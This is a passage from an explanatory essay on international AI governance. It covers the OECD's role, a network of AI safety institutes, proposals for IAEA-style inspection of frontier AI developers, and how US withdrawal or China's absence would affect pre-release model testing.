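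The comparison with the internet fails on enforcement, though. Internet standards are partly self-enforcing because a network that ignores them can't exchange data with the rest, but an AI developer that ignores a testing standard can still sell its model everywhere. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and this also affects access to models. An institute in Nairobi could hire excellent staff, earn accreditation and still never see a model before its release if a company in California decided not to share it.

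### Create an institution that can check

The September call asks governments only to explore a new institution. Others have been more definite. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most capable AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The argument depends on what rivals can know about each other:

1. Some frontier models may become so dangerous that states should delay or restrict them.
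2. A state won't hold back its own developers for long if it suspects that a rival isn't doing the same.
3. Public promises can't remove that suspicion.
4. Inspectors with access to developers and data centres might.
5. No existing body has that access in both the United States and China.

If the premises hold, the OECD and the Network can't do this job, even if they do everything else well. The Network measures models it is given and has no way to find one that a state or company is hiding.

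The main objection to international AI inspections is that the two states whose consent matters most, the United States and China, haven't asked for them. Rivalry alone doesn't make inspections impossible, since the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA when it began in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. But AI models are harder to track than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and count, because anyone with a model's file can copy it. AI inspectors would probably have to monitor the chips and electricity that large training runs need, and could miss smaller runs or improvements that need little computing power. They would also need an agreed measure of dangerous capability, which would require the kind of testing that the national institutes do.

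These views conflict less than their supporters suggest. A few institutes could develop test methods, many others could apply them, and the UN could hear from everyone else. Only inspection requires the United States and China to agree first, so it makes little sense to delay the other work until they do.

### If Washington steps back or Beijing stays outside

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that the United States would resist efforts to control it. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says "robust" regulation, which would mean he was objecting to strict rules of any kind, while Anadolu Agency's Turkish report of the speech (2026) says "globalist" regulation, which would mean he was objecting to rules from abroad.

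Under either version, the United States can remain a member of the OECD and the Network, because neither body's agreements on AI are binding. It is therefore more likely to reduce its participation than to leave, and its institute has already missed the third joint exercise.

The OECD could cope fairly well if the United States abstained. Its Recommendation would remain in force, and laws in other countries would keep the definition they borrowed from it. The other members could even adopt stricter wording, but it would not apply to the United States, where most leading developers are based. An American government that stayed and blocked revisions would do more harm than one that abstained.

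The Network would lose more if the US left. Testing would continue, because Britain's institute has its own arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the EU can order access to models on its market. But the US government has already imposed export controls on some of Anthropic's models, and it could probably use the same powers to stop a company from sending an unreleased model to the British institute. The remaining members could still agree on how to test, but they might be able to test frontier models only after release, too late to prevent some of the harm.

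Many of China's best models are open-weight, so institutes can test them without anyone's permission once they are released. But because China is outside the network, institutes can't test those models before release, ask the developer for details of its safeguards or expect it to fix what they find. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public, so a norm of testing before release that leaves out Chinese developers would miss the models for which early testing matters most.

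A few common methods might still reach China even though it isn't a member of the Network. The Network's guidance is public, so Chinese developers can follow it, and American officials could bring it to the bilateral talks. Those talks could also influence which norms developers follow. The OECD has a careful definition of an AI incident, but if the United States and China agree on which incidents they must report to each other, frontier developers will probably pay more attention to that list than to the OECD's definition.
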